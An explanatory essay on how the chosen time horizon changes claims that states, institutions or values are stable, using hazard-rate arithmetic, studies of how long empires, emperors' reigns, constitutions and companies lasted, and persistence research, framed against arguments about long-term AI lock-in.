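# How the Choice of Time Horizon Shapes Claims of Stability in Long-Term AI Risk Arguments

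## What a time horizon is and how it enters claims of stability

A time horizon is the period over which someone judges a claim about the future. Many arguments about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence rest on a claim that something, such as a government or a set of values, will last. Whether such a claim is true usually depends on the period, which people often leave out.

A regime with a constant 1% chance of falling each year has about a 90% chance of lasting 10 years, a 37% chance of lasting 100 years, and a 0.004% chance, or one in 23,000, of lasting 1,000 years. Someone who calls this regime stable and someone who calls it doomed can both be right if they have different periods in mind, even if they agree on every fact about it.

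"Time horizon" in this sense is unrelated to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the phrase differently, to mean the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability.

### Hazard, survival and half-life

The 1% in the example is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. Engineers use the same quantity for machine parts. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, compares it to a car's speedometer reading. A reading of 45 miles an hour gives the car's speed only at that instant, and the speed may change in the next.

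The annual risk of collapse applies only to regimes that have lasted so far, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose 1,000 regimes each have a constant 1 percent chance of collapsing each year. Ten collapse in the first year. After a century about 366 remain, and three or four of those collapse in the following year. An observer who counted collapses would see them become rarer and might conclude that the surviving regimes had become more stable, even though each one's annual risk had stayed the same.

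The survival probability, S(T), is the chance that the thing still exists after a time T. The half-life is the time that chance takes to fall by half, which is about 69 years for the regime.

To get from hazard to survival when the hazard changes over time, cut the period into short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is one minus the hazard times the length of the slice. Surviving the whole period means getting through every slice, so these chances multiply. Multiplying a great many numbers just below one comes to the same thing as adding up the hazards and taking the exponential of minus the total:

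S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

Here h(t) is the hazard at time t. Engineers call its integral from the start to the horizon the cumulative hazard. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, this total is 0.1 after a decade, 1 after a century and 10 after a millennium. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but the exponential of its negative is the probability of surviving to the horizon. For a century, that is exp(−1), or about 37%.

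If "stable" means at least a 90% chance of survival, for example, the formula also gives the highest hazard at which a claim of stability holds over a given horizon.

| Time horizon | Survival probability at a 1% yearly hazard | Highest constant hazard that leaves a 90% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | about 1% a year |
| 100 years | 37% | about 0.1% a year |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | about 0.01% a year |
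| 1 million years | practically zero | about 1 in 10 million a year |

Any constant hazard above zero drives the survival probability toward zero over time, so a low hazard is not enough to show that something will last forever. The survival probability levels off above zero only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough that its cumulative total stays below some finite limit.

Hazards can also rise over time. In a NIST worked example, the formula for fuel pumps that wear out gives a 3% chance of failure in the first year and about 30% within five years. Anyone who assumed the first year's rate was constant would expect only about 15% of the pumps to fail in five years. A short record is a poor guide to a longer horizon unless there is reason to think the hazard stays constant.

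### What "is it stable?" leaves open

In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts from ecology and judged the general term "stability" too ambiguous to be useful. They wanted ecologists to say instead whether a system stays essentially unchanged, returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, or simply continues to exist. A system can have one of these properties without another. For example, a parliamentary democracy may last for centuries even though its government changes every few years.

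Grimm and Wissel also drew up a checklist for statements about stability. Its entries include the variable of interest, the disturbance and the time scale, but not probability. If we add probability, "is it stable?" becomes four questions: what lasts, against which disturbances, over what period, and with what probability?

A hazard rate is always the rate of a particular event. Rodríguez's *Survival Models*, a set of lecture notes on the statistics of waiting times, starts from the wait for a "well-defined event". Such an event is easy to identify for a fuel pump, but for a society the choice of event can determine whether it counts as stable. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this difficulty in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Nearly every society persists under a loose enough standard of sameness, while under a strict one even a society caught in an endless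 cycle of boom and bust does not count as stuck, because its condition keeps changing. Claims that several features will all last are also weaker than they sound, because independent hazards add. If a regime and its official religion each face an independent 1% yearly hazard, the chance that both are still there after a century is only about one in seven.

Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, say that anyone assessing a system's resilience must specify both the state of the system and the disturbances. They add that undesirable states, such as polluted water supplies and dictatorships, can also be highly resilient. People may want stability against some disturbances but not others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider institutions that would withstand everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic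 votes or moral reflection.

Suppose that foreign invasion accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the regime's 1% yearly hazard. In a world without foreign powers, the regime's chance of lasting a century would rise from 37% to 67%, but its chance of lasting a millennium would rise only to just under 2%. An argument that rules out the largest single cause of collapse can therefore change the verdict on stability at one horizon but not at a longer one.

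Whether a change makes a society more stable can depend on the period considered. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of the iron axe. Axes probably helped early farming societies persist, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Over a longer period, once forest cover fell below some threshold, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil, and the society was less able to persist than before.

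A carefully stated period can get lost when others repeat the claim. Writing on Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his view as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" within the next 1,000 years. Lasting a thousand years is far short of lasting forever, since a regime with a half-life of 1,000 years has an even chance of surviving that long but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving 10,000 years. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5%, and some of the disagreement may come from the change of period.

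**With what probability.** Conservation biology has a definition that covers all four points. In 1981 Mark Shaffer defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of still existing after 1,000 years, despite natural catastrophes and the foreseeable effects of chance on its numbers, environment and genes. *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) reports that Shaffer chose the two figures "tentatively and arbitrarily" and recognised that the acceptable level of risk was a matter for society as well as for science. Later biologists mostly used a far weaker standard, a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years. At a constant hazard, a population that only just meets the 100-year version would be called viable with a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years, whereas Shaffer required 99%.

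### Why arguments about AI depend on the horizon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, which researchers cannot yet do dependably. Human rulers die and their successors want other things, which limits how long institutions last. Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions run by aligned AGI could avoid this limit.

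Much of the argument over AI risk is about what would follow. Some people fear a bad state that never ends, such as a world dictatorship or another existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They can take some comfort from the fact that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, but it is not clear how much. Caplan, in an earlier post on Econlib (2005), asked whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Other people hope for a good state that never ends, such as one in which basic human rights are always protected.

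MacAskill describes, but disagrees with, the objection that over "sufficiently long time horizons" the effects of present actions wash out, meaning that they fade until they make no difference to what happens later. Much depends on how long is sufficient. An effect that fades over 10,000 years would last longer than written history has so far, but that is negligible beside the trillions of years that life in space might last.

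Finnveden and colleagues open their paper with five pictures of the long-run future, which they label A to E:

- A: humanity will almost certainly go extinct within the next million years.
- B: intelligent life will spread through the stars and evolve, under Darwinian pressure, towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- C: moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the greatest happiness of all creatures.
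- D: the choices of intelligent beings are deeply uncertain, and there will never be a time when anyone can predict them for the following 1,000 years.
- E: people could stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, so that the long run depends on what happens early on.

The broad outcome is already certain if A, B or C is true, and will never be certain if D is true. Finnveden and colleagues defend E, which says that the outcome is not yet certain but could become so fairly soon. They argue only that E is feasible, not that it is likely. They accept that there are also reasonable arguments for A, B and C, but think D is improbable.

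How much these pictures conflict depends on the period considered. If "almost certainly" in A means 99%, and the risk is spread evenly over a million years, the yearly hazard is about 1 in 217,000 and humanity has a 99.95% chance of surviving any given century. A person can therefore believe A and feel quite safe about the next hundred years, unless most of the danger comes early. B and C give no dates. They concern where intelligent life ends up, so either is compatible with a 10,000-year dictatorship along the way.

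D concerns a 1,000-year window that moves forward with the present, so someone who accepts D can still forecast the next decade with confidence. D does conflict with E. If anyone ever builds an institution as durable as E allows, some choices over the following 1,000 years become predictable, and D is false from then on. A much less durable institution would also make D false. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, an institution's yearly risk of failure can be as high as about 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the limit for the same chance of lasting a million years.

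## How long states, empires and dynasties have lasted

Researchers have estimated states' yearly risk of collapse from lists of how long past states lasted. Several of these lists use data from Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who measured the areas of empires on maps in historical atlases. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used Taagepera's figures for 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. A constant yearly risk of collapse produces this pattern, so if Arbesman is right, an empire that has lasted 200 years is as likely to fall in the next year as one that has lasted 20.

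A mean lifespan of 220 years corresponds to a hazard of about 0.45% a year and a half-life of about 150 years. An empire with that hazard has an 80% chance of lasting 50 years, a 63% chance of lasting a century, a 10% chance of lasting 500 years and a 1% chance of lasting 1,000. If "stable" means at least a 90% chance of survival, the empire is stable over periods of up to 23 years.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. The mean was higher, at 298 years, but the distribution again looked exponential. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with the same mean. A standard test of fit gave a p-value of 0.71, which means that if lifespans were exponential, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large 71% of the time. That p-value is a little too high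 because Ciliberti estimated the mean from the same data. Ciliberti also notes that a high p-value shows only a lack of evidence against the exponential distribution.

Raising the mean lifespan from 220 to 298 years has a proportionally larger effect on the chance of survival over long horizons. The chance of lasting 50 years rises from 80% to 85%, while the chance of lasting 1,000 years more than triples, from 1% to 3.5%. Five of Ciliberti's 168 empires, or 3%, lasted that long.

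A constant hazard means that an empire that has survived several centuries of trouble is as likely to fall in the next year as a new one, which is surprising. Ciliberti attributes this to empires competing with their neighbours for the same resources. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. Each competitor has to keep adapting just to hold its place, so long survival brings no lasting advantage.

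### The evidence that states age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead, in *The vulnerability of aging states*, that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. They studied 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, taken from MOROS (short for "mortality of states"), a dataset built by co-author Luke Kemp. They left out later states, partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave differently, as Marten Scheffer explains in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023).

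Kemp describes some of the team's checks in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (BBC, 2024). The team found the same pattern among 291 polities in Seshat, a database that archaeologists and historians maintain. The pattern held when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families die out or quarrel over the succession. Where historians disagreed about dates, the team used both upper and lower estimates. However, Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS, so the agreement between the two databases is weaker confirmation than it seems.

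States age differently from people. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to a University of Exeter press release on the study, so few people live past 100. A state's risk of ending stops rising at about 200 years, and *The vulnerability of aging states* gives this as the reason some states can persist for millennia. Headlines like Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) are therefore misleading, because a 200-year-old state is at greater risk than a new one but has no fixed lifespan. An average lifespan of 200 years also doesn't show that states age, because a risk that stays constant over time can produce the same average.

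To see what ageing would change, suppose a state's yearly risk of ending starts at 0.1%, climbs steadily to 0.7% by age 200 and then stays there. The figures are made up but follow the shape Scheffer and colleagues found. They give a mean lifespan of 216 years, so nobody could tell such states from Arbesman's empires by the average alone.

| Chance of lasting a further | Constant hazard, any age | Rising hazard, new state | Rising hazard, 200-year-old state |
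|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 80% | 92% | 70% |
| 100 years | 63% | 78% | 50% |
| 200 years | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| 1,000 years | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If states become more likely to end as they get older, the new state has an 8% chance of ending in the next 50 years and the old one a 30% chance. With a constant hazard, both have a 20% chance. New states are also less likely to end within the next century if states age than if the hazard is constant. Over 1,000 years, whether states age makes little difference, because every state in the table is almost certain to end.

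Chinese history gives some support to the idea that states become more likely to collapse as they age. Over the past two thousand years, dynasties there lasted at most about 300 years, according to Washington State University. If their risk of collapse had been constant and their mean lifespan 220 years, like that of Arbesman's empires, about a quarter of them should have lasted more than 300 years. The expected share would be smaller if the typical dynasty was much shorter-lived than those empires.

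Survival statistics cannot show why states would age. Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense. Scheffer suspects that old states recover more slowly from shocks. Archaeologists have some evidence of this from the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. The Pueblo crises came roughly two centuries apart, in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. But these were cycles in farming populations, and Resource reports that comparable data do not exist for most premodern states.

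Kemp puts more weight on inequality in a later book, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), in which he blames corrupt elites for the fall of many states. According to Noema's *Humanity’s Endgame*, he argues that autocracy and social complexity look like strengths but conceal weaknesses. Kemp also argues that more democratic societies tend to last longer. Scheffer, however, told Resource that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival.

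Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, go further and treat decline as built into empires from the start. Their model describes an empire's area, x, as a share of its peak:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt))

Here r is the rate at which the empire would grow if nothing held it back, t is the time since the peak (negative before it), and α is the rate at which the burden of running the empire grows. Long before the peak, the exponential term is close to zero, so the empire grows at nearly the rate r. At the peak, the term equals one and growth stops, after which the empire shrinks. For Britain, the best-fitting α is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles every ten years. Roman and colleagues compare this with the number of British colonial officers, which grew by 5–7% a year, from about 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 in 1954.

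The curve fits all fourteen empires that Roman and colleagues tried, but this is weak evidence that empires have to decline, because all fourteen had already declined and the equation makes the burden grow with time whatever the rulers do. The same curve fits Nazi Germany, which fell because it lost a war. Roman and colleagues also smoothed the data by removing sudden losses of territory that they thought implausible. They removed Portugal's loss of 90% of its empire between 1820 and 1822, for example, even though Brazil declared independence in 1822. Ciliberti, who measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed at their largest until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank over about the last fifth of their existence.

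Another possible source of the 200-year figure is a computer simulation of Old World states, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. In the simulation, a state collapses from within once its elite outgrows the opportunities open to it. This takes about 500 years for the first states and about 200 for later ones, which start with larger populations. Only 30% of the simulated states end this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all collapse from within, because few rivals are big enough to invade them. If real states worked like this, ageing should be easiest to see in large empires, but Arbesman and Ciliberti did not find it in their study of empires.

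### Why the studies disagree

Estimates of how long empires lasted differ partly because they use different starting points. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, Taagepera (1978) counted an empire's duration from the year it first reached 80% of its maximum stable size (excluding brief peaks) to the year it first fell back to 50%. Egypt's New Empire began around 1550 BC and had faded by about 800 BC, but by this measure it lasted 500 years, from 1500 to 1000 BC.

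Arbesman used these durations, which leave out an empire's years of growth. Scheffer and colleagues found states to be safest in those years, so leaving them out could hide some of the ageing. This cannot fully explain why Arbesman found no ageing, because Ciliberti counted from an empire's beginning to its end and also found none.

Arbesman's sample is also too small to show whether old empires were at greater risk, since only 15 of the 41 empires lasted more than 200 years. Very short-lived empires are scarce. Two of the 41 ended within 50 years and sixteen in the next 50, whereas a constant hazard would give about eight in the first period and seven in the second. Young empires may have been safe, or the shortage may come from how Taagepera chose cases. For the period before 600 BC, the list omits empires that scored too low on area multiplied by time, so a short-lived empire had to be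 large to be included.

MOROS may have a similar gap. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that one test of a state was whether its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This test tends to exclude polities that fell apart when their founder died, which would make young states look safer than they were. It is harder to see how the test could make the risk keep rising until a state is 200 years old.

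The choice of very old cases also matters, and the ancient kingdom of Elam, in what is now Iran, has a surprisingly large effect. At 1,000 years, it is the longest-lived empire on Arbesman's list. Taagepera put a question mark beside that figure and suspected that Elam looked durable only because nobody knew about its breakdowns. Kemp left Elam out of MOROS, together with Venice, the Papal States and 27 other polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain. Ciliberti included both Elam, at about 2,000 years, and Venice.

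In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the lifespans vary, equals the mean. If the hazard rises with age, the standard deviation is smaller than the mean. On Arbesman's list, the standard deviation is 193 years and the mean is 215, which is fairly close, but without Elam they are 150 and 196. In Ciliberti's data, removing Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, which each lasted about 2,000 years, lowers the standard deviation from 310 to about 250 but the mean only from 298 to 277. Gaps this large could arise by chance, so they do not show that empires age, but they make the evidence for a constant hazard weaker than the good fit suggests.

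Researchers also have to decide when one empire becomes another. In an earlier paper of the same series, Taagepera asked whether Alexander the Great created an empire or merely seized the Persian one. Arbesman's list has the Achaemenid empire of Persia lasting 320 years, from 540 to 220 BC. Alexander conquered it more than a century before that end date, so the entry apparently includes the Greek rulers who followed. Parthia's 700 years likewise include the Sasanian dynasty, which overthrew the Parthians in AD 224. Splitting these entries at each conquest would give more empires with shorter lives.

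Rome is the best-known example of the difficulty of measuring how long a state lasted. Arbesman's list has Rome lasting 400 years and Byzantium, its eastern continuation, 350. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as single empires that each lasted just over a thousand years, but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. Kemp mentions three possible dates for the end of Byzantium: its losses to the Islamic caliphates in the 7th century, the crusaders' sack of Constantinople in 1204 and the fall of the city in 1453. If Byzantium began with the final division of the Roman Empire in 395, it lasted about 250, 809 or 1,058 years. If it was the same state that Augustus ruled, it lasted nearly 1,500 years by the latest of those dates.

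MOROS also mixes very different kinds of ending. Kemp counts the complete collapse of a society, a coup that brought in a new dynasty, and Rome's change from republic to empire as endings. The combined risk of all these is higher than the risk of collapse alone, and it could rise with age even if the risk of collapse did not. A stricter version of the dataset counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years, and a separate list covers 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts MOROS, advises researchers to run any analysis on every version.

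For the first two centuries, the evidence for ageing is somewhat better than the evidence for a constant hazard. Scheffer and colleagues had the larger sample, and the pattern they found held up in several checks. But Ciliberti's more recent result does not fit that pattern, and some people think that risk falls with age. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, attributes to Nassim Taleb the idea that civilisations "age" in reverse, so that each year of survival increases their remaining life expectancy.

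### How long emperors reigned

Rulers don't last nearly as long as states. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood describes a study with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg of the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. Reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. An emperor who had ruled for decades was no more likely to lose the throne in the coming year than one who had just taken it. Age at accession made no difference either, which is odd because older people are more likely to die.

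A half-life of 10 years means that an emperor's reign had about a 7% chance of ending each year. A new emperor had a 3% chance of ruling for 50 years. By the 90% standard, a reign was stable for only a year and a half, the length of time it had a 90% chance of lasting. At that rate, a dynasty that lasted 300 years would have had about twenty emperors.

A Roman emperor's risk of violent death varied with how long he had ruled. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) examines violent deaths among the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. Its fitted curve implies a risk of about 27% a year at the end of an emperor's first year, falling to less than 2% a year after ten. The risk jumps after 13 years of rule, then declines again. Emperors who inherited the throne tended to rule longer than those who seized it or were appointed by the senate.

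The jump at 13 years may not mean much. Saleh's earlier analysis of the same 69 emperors also found a late peak, at about 15 years, but the part of the formula that produces it accounts for only 12% of the emperors (eight or nine men). When Ramos and colleagues added the Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175, they needed a curve with five pieces to fit the data.

The Chinese and Roman results also measure different events. Haywood's team counted the end of a reign, whereas Ramos and colleagues counted only violent deaths. Augustus ruled for 40 years and probably died of natural causes, so Ramos and colleagues treat his record as ending without a violent death.

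Haywood concludes that a society can be stable without stable rulers. The average Chinese emperor reigned for about 14 years, but the office lasted for more than 2,100 years, with interruptions.

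## What outlasts a state: constitutions, organisations, religions and customs

China's office of emperor outlasted one dynasty after another, and Confucian scholarship outlasted the office. Whether imperial China was stable depends on whether someone means the dynasties, the office or the scholarship.

| What lasts | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A reign | 14 years on average | The emperor dies, abdicates or loses the throne |
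| A dynasty | 15 to about 400 years | Another family takes the throne |
| The imperial office | More than 2,100 years, with interruptions | Nobody rules as emperor |
| The civil service examinations | 1,300 years, or more than 2,000 | The court stops holding them |
| Confucian learning | About 2,500 years so far | Nobody studies the texts |

The best-known Chinese dynasties, such as the Tang (289 years), the Ming (276) and the Qing (268), lasted a few centuries. People often say this of Chinese dynasties in general, but the Qin, who created the imperial office in 221 BC, lost it after 15 years, and the Sui kept it for only 37. The Han count as one dynasty of about 400 years or two of about 200 years each, depending on whether the usurper who held the throne from AD 9 to 23 is treated as a break.

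Historians disagree about when the examinations began. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, traces them to the Han dynasty and reckons their core elements lasted for more than two millennia. Many historians instead start with the regular written examinations that the court introduced around AD 600, about 1,300 years before their abolition in 1905. Confucius died in 479 BC, so the learning candidates had to master is older than the imperial office. It also didn't depend on any one state, since scholars in Korea, Japan and Vietnam taught it too. But from the fourteenth century candidates had to know Confucius through the commentaries of Zhu Xi, who lived some 1,600 years after him, and it is debatable how far this was the same learning.

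The fall of a dynasty always ended a reign, but most reigns ended with a relative taking over. A dynasty's hazard is therefore the hazard of a reign multiplied by the share of endings that bring down the whole family. If that share is one in twenty, a 7% yearly hazard for reigns implies a 0.35% yearly hazard for the dynasty and an average life of about 290 years. Succession alone raises the chance of still holding the throne after 50 years from 3% for a new emperor to 84% for the dynasty.

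### Constitutions and companies

Most written constitutions end long before the states they govern. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) listed 792 constitutions adopted by independent countries between 1789 and 2006. They counted a constitution as over once a country replaced or formally suspended it. They estimate that half end within 18 years and that 19% reach 50. If the risk of ending were the same every year and half still ended within 18 years, only 15% would reach 50, which suggests that older constitutions are a little safer than young ones.

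*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, estimates that half of constitutions have ended by age 19. They compare constitutions to marriages in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). Among Norwegian couples, the yearly risk of divorce peaks in the sixth year. For constitutions, the yearly risk of ending peaks at about 2.7% at age 15 and falls to about 2% by age 50. These figures are hard to reconcile with the book's estimate, because if the risk never exceeded 2.7%, at least about 60% of constitutions would survive to age 19. Perhaps the curve smooths away some of the early deaths. The 2007 draft had two peaks, at about 10 and 35 years, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both versions show the risk falling by age 50.

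How long constitutions last varies greatly by place and period. The average constitution lasted 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The average lifespan also fell, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since.

A constitution can also end without much else changing. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844, but Elkins and colleagues judge that its government stayed authoritarian throughout. In Chile, by contrast, General Pinochet's 1980 constitution survived the return to democracy, though with large amendments. Using the lifetime of constitutions to estimate the lifetime of regimes would therefore give too low a figure for the Dominican Republic and too high a figure for Chile.

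Companies are about as short-lived as constitutions. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found that in every line of business, a company's risk of dying stayed roughly constant as it aged, and the half-life was about a decade.

The estimated half-life depends on whether surviving companies are included. Among companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period, it was about 7 years. That estimate leaves out companies still trading in 2009, some of which were among the oldest. When Daepp and colleagues included them, the hazard fell to 5.8% a year, which gives a half-life of 12 years.

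The definition of death matters far more. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. If only bankruptcy and liquidation count as the end of a company, and companies that left the market for other reasons would otherwise have failed at the same rate, the hazard is about 0.5% a year and the half-life about 150 years, much the same as for Arbesman's empires. That half-life is probably too long, because the database lists the causes of another 28% of disappearances only as "other". If all of those were failures too, the half-life would be about 33 years. A merger may hardly matter to an investor but may count as the company's end for someone who cares about how it treats its workers.

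### Universities and religious bodies

The oldest universities and churches have lasted much longer than this. The University of Bologna dates its founding to 1088, there was teaching at Oxford by 1096, and the Catholic Church is older than any state in Europe. But survivors alone are not enough to estimate a hazard rate. For medieval universities, an estimate would require a list of all of them, including those that closed, with their closing dates.

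Measuring how long an organisation has lasted would also require deciding how to treat periods when it didn't exist. The University of Cologne opened in 1388, closed in 1798 under French rule and reopened in 1919. It is more than 600 years old if counted from its first opening, or a little over 100 if counted from its reopening. Similarly, Pope Clement XIV dissolved the Jesuits, a Catholic order known for its schools, in 1773, and Pius VII restored the order in 1814.

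Religious bodies can also share a single risk. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed roughly 800 monasteries and other religious houses in England and Wales, some of which had stood for centuries. Anyone estimating their risk of closure from the previous hundred years would have concluded that most had centuries left. Counting 800 houses instead of 80 would not have improved the estimate much, because they all depended on the same king.

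Survival is also weak evidence that an organisation still does what its founders wanted. The Puritans who founded Harvard in 1636 mainly wanted a supply of educated ministers. Nearly four centuries later the college is rich and famous, but training ministers is a very small part of its work.

### Differences that seem to last for centuries

Economists have looked for traces of the past that no organisation maintains. In persistence studies, they test whether a historical difference between places, such as in the use of the plough, predicts a difference between them today. Persistence here means a lasting link between past and present, not a low hazard.

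In a well-known study of the African slave trade, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that members of groups that lost more people to the trade are less trusting today. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, other Africans, sometimes neighbours or relatives, seized most captives, so people had good reason to distrust those around them. Poverty could also explain this pattern, since poor places tend to have low trust. Voth therefore gives weight to Nunn and Wantchekon's finding that people who had moved away from heavily raided areas were still less trusting.

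Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns whose inhabitants had massacred Jews in the Middle Ages had more antisemitic violence and more antisemitic attitudes in the 1920s and 1930s than other German towns. If parents passed the hatred on to their children, it survived for about six centuries, through the Reformation and the rise and fall of several states.

Such comparisons can mislead because places near each other tend to be alike. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, asks readers to imagine a map of towns on which height shows income. Rich towns usually have rich neighbours, so the map has broad hills and valleys. A map of medieval heresy trials would have them too. If one map is laid over the other, its hills have a good chance of lining up with the other's hills or valleys, even if heresy has nothing to do with income. Two hundred towns then provide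 about as much evidence as a handful of independent cases, and a coincidence can look like strong evidence in standard significance tests.

Kelly measured the effect by simulating 200 sites scattered over a square, with two unrelated patterns in which nearby sites had similar values. When the similarity extended over about a third of the square's width, nearly half of the comparisons passed a test that unrelated data should pass only 5% of the time. Kelly then checked the leading result in each of 27 published studies and found that only about a quarter were robust.

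Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, later retested 30 studies with more controls. They removed broad geographical trends and divided each map into a few large regions, usually four, so that most places in one region were far from those in another. Most of the original papers had reported a probability of about one in a thousand or less that chance alone would produce so strong a link. In the retest, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level and two more at 10%. The link between the slave trade and trust had a p-value of 0.58, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong more than half the time. The link between medieval and modern antisemitism had a lower p-value, 0.07.

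Conley and Kelly stress that a failed retest does not show that the past had no effect. With only four regions, an estimate has to be about 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual 2, so their test will miss many real effects of moderate size. But in two thirds of the studies, at least one region showed an effect in the opposite direction to the overall result, which counts against the claim that a single cause has operated everywhere for centuries.

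Voth, replying to earlier critics, concludes that persistence is real. He has most confidence in studies that measure the same trait at both dates, because they give researchers fewer ways to search for a match and because parents do pass attitudes on. In a German survey, parents' trust and willingness to take risks predicted those of their grown-up children, but explained only 7–11% of the variation. He is more doubtful that, for example, a country's technology in 1000 BC helps to explain its income today, since that technology is a poor guide to incomes in the centuries between. Evidence from migrants also helps, because it rules out the influence of present surroundings. But it does not answer Kelly's objection, since the migrants' ancestors may have had much else in common with neighbouring peoples.

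The two sides have since moved closer on the statistics. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that when neighbours resemble each other strongly enough, the usual corrections still leave spurious results. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), who include one of the main defenders of persistence studies, then published software in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* that lets other researchers apply Müller and Watson's tests.

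Even a sound finding of persistence can leave unclear what persisted. After 1945, the Soviet Union expelled the Germans from Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, and settled the city and the surrounding area with its own citizens. Yet self-employment was common in much the same industries in 2010 as in 1925. Michael Fritsch and colleagues suggested that the newcomers had become aware of local opportunities for small businesses and passed this awareness on to their children. Voth thinks the surviving factories and the region's geography are a more likely explanation, which would mean that the pattern is not evidence of a lasting culture of enterprise.

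A custom or attitude can also disappear from view and come back. Austrian towns that had suffered in the Turkish invasions of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were no more right-wing than others for most of the twentieth century. When the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005, it gained more support in those towns than in others. An observer in 1990 would have concluded that the old hostility had ended, so a single end date means little for a custom or attitude that can lie dormant.

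### What close votes show

A law can last for a century even if the vote that passed it made little difference, because the law might have passed a few years later anyway. California voters narrowly approved women's suffrage in 1911. Michigan voters narrowly rejected it in 1912, then approved it in 1918. The policy has lasted more than a century in both states, but the 1912 rejection delayed it in Michigan by only six years.

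Economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured this kind of difference across more than 800 policies that American states had put to a referendum since 1900. He included only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The weather or a late advertisement can decide a vote that close, so the policies that just passed should be similar in popularity, subject and everything else to those that just failed. Any later gap between the two groups is probably due to the vote itself.

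A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Narrowly passing therefore made a policy about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force. Someone who looked only at the policies that passed, and attributed their survival entirely to the vote, would estimate its effect at about twice its actual size.

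The gap can close when governments repeal policies that passed or adopt policies that failed. In these data the second happened more often. Many of the defeated policies passed within the first few decades, after which such changes became rare. By Freitas-Groff's estimate, the gap fell by half in about 50 years. Had it kept halving every 50 years, it would have fallen to 25 points after a century, but it was still about 40. He thinks the most likely reason is that people stop paying attention to a policy once the campaign is over, so it remains in force, or remains unadopted, whatever voters now want.

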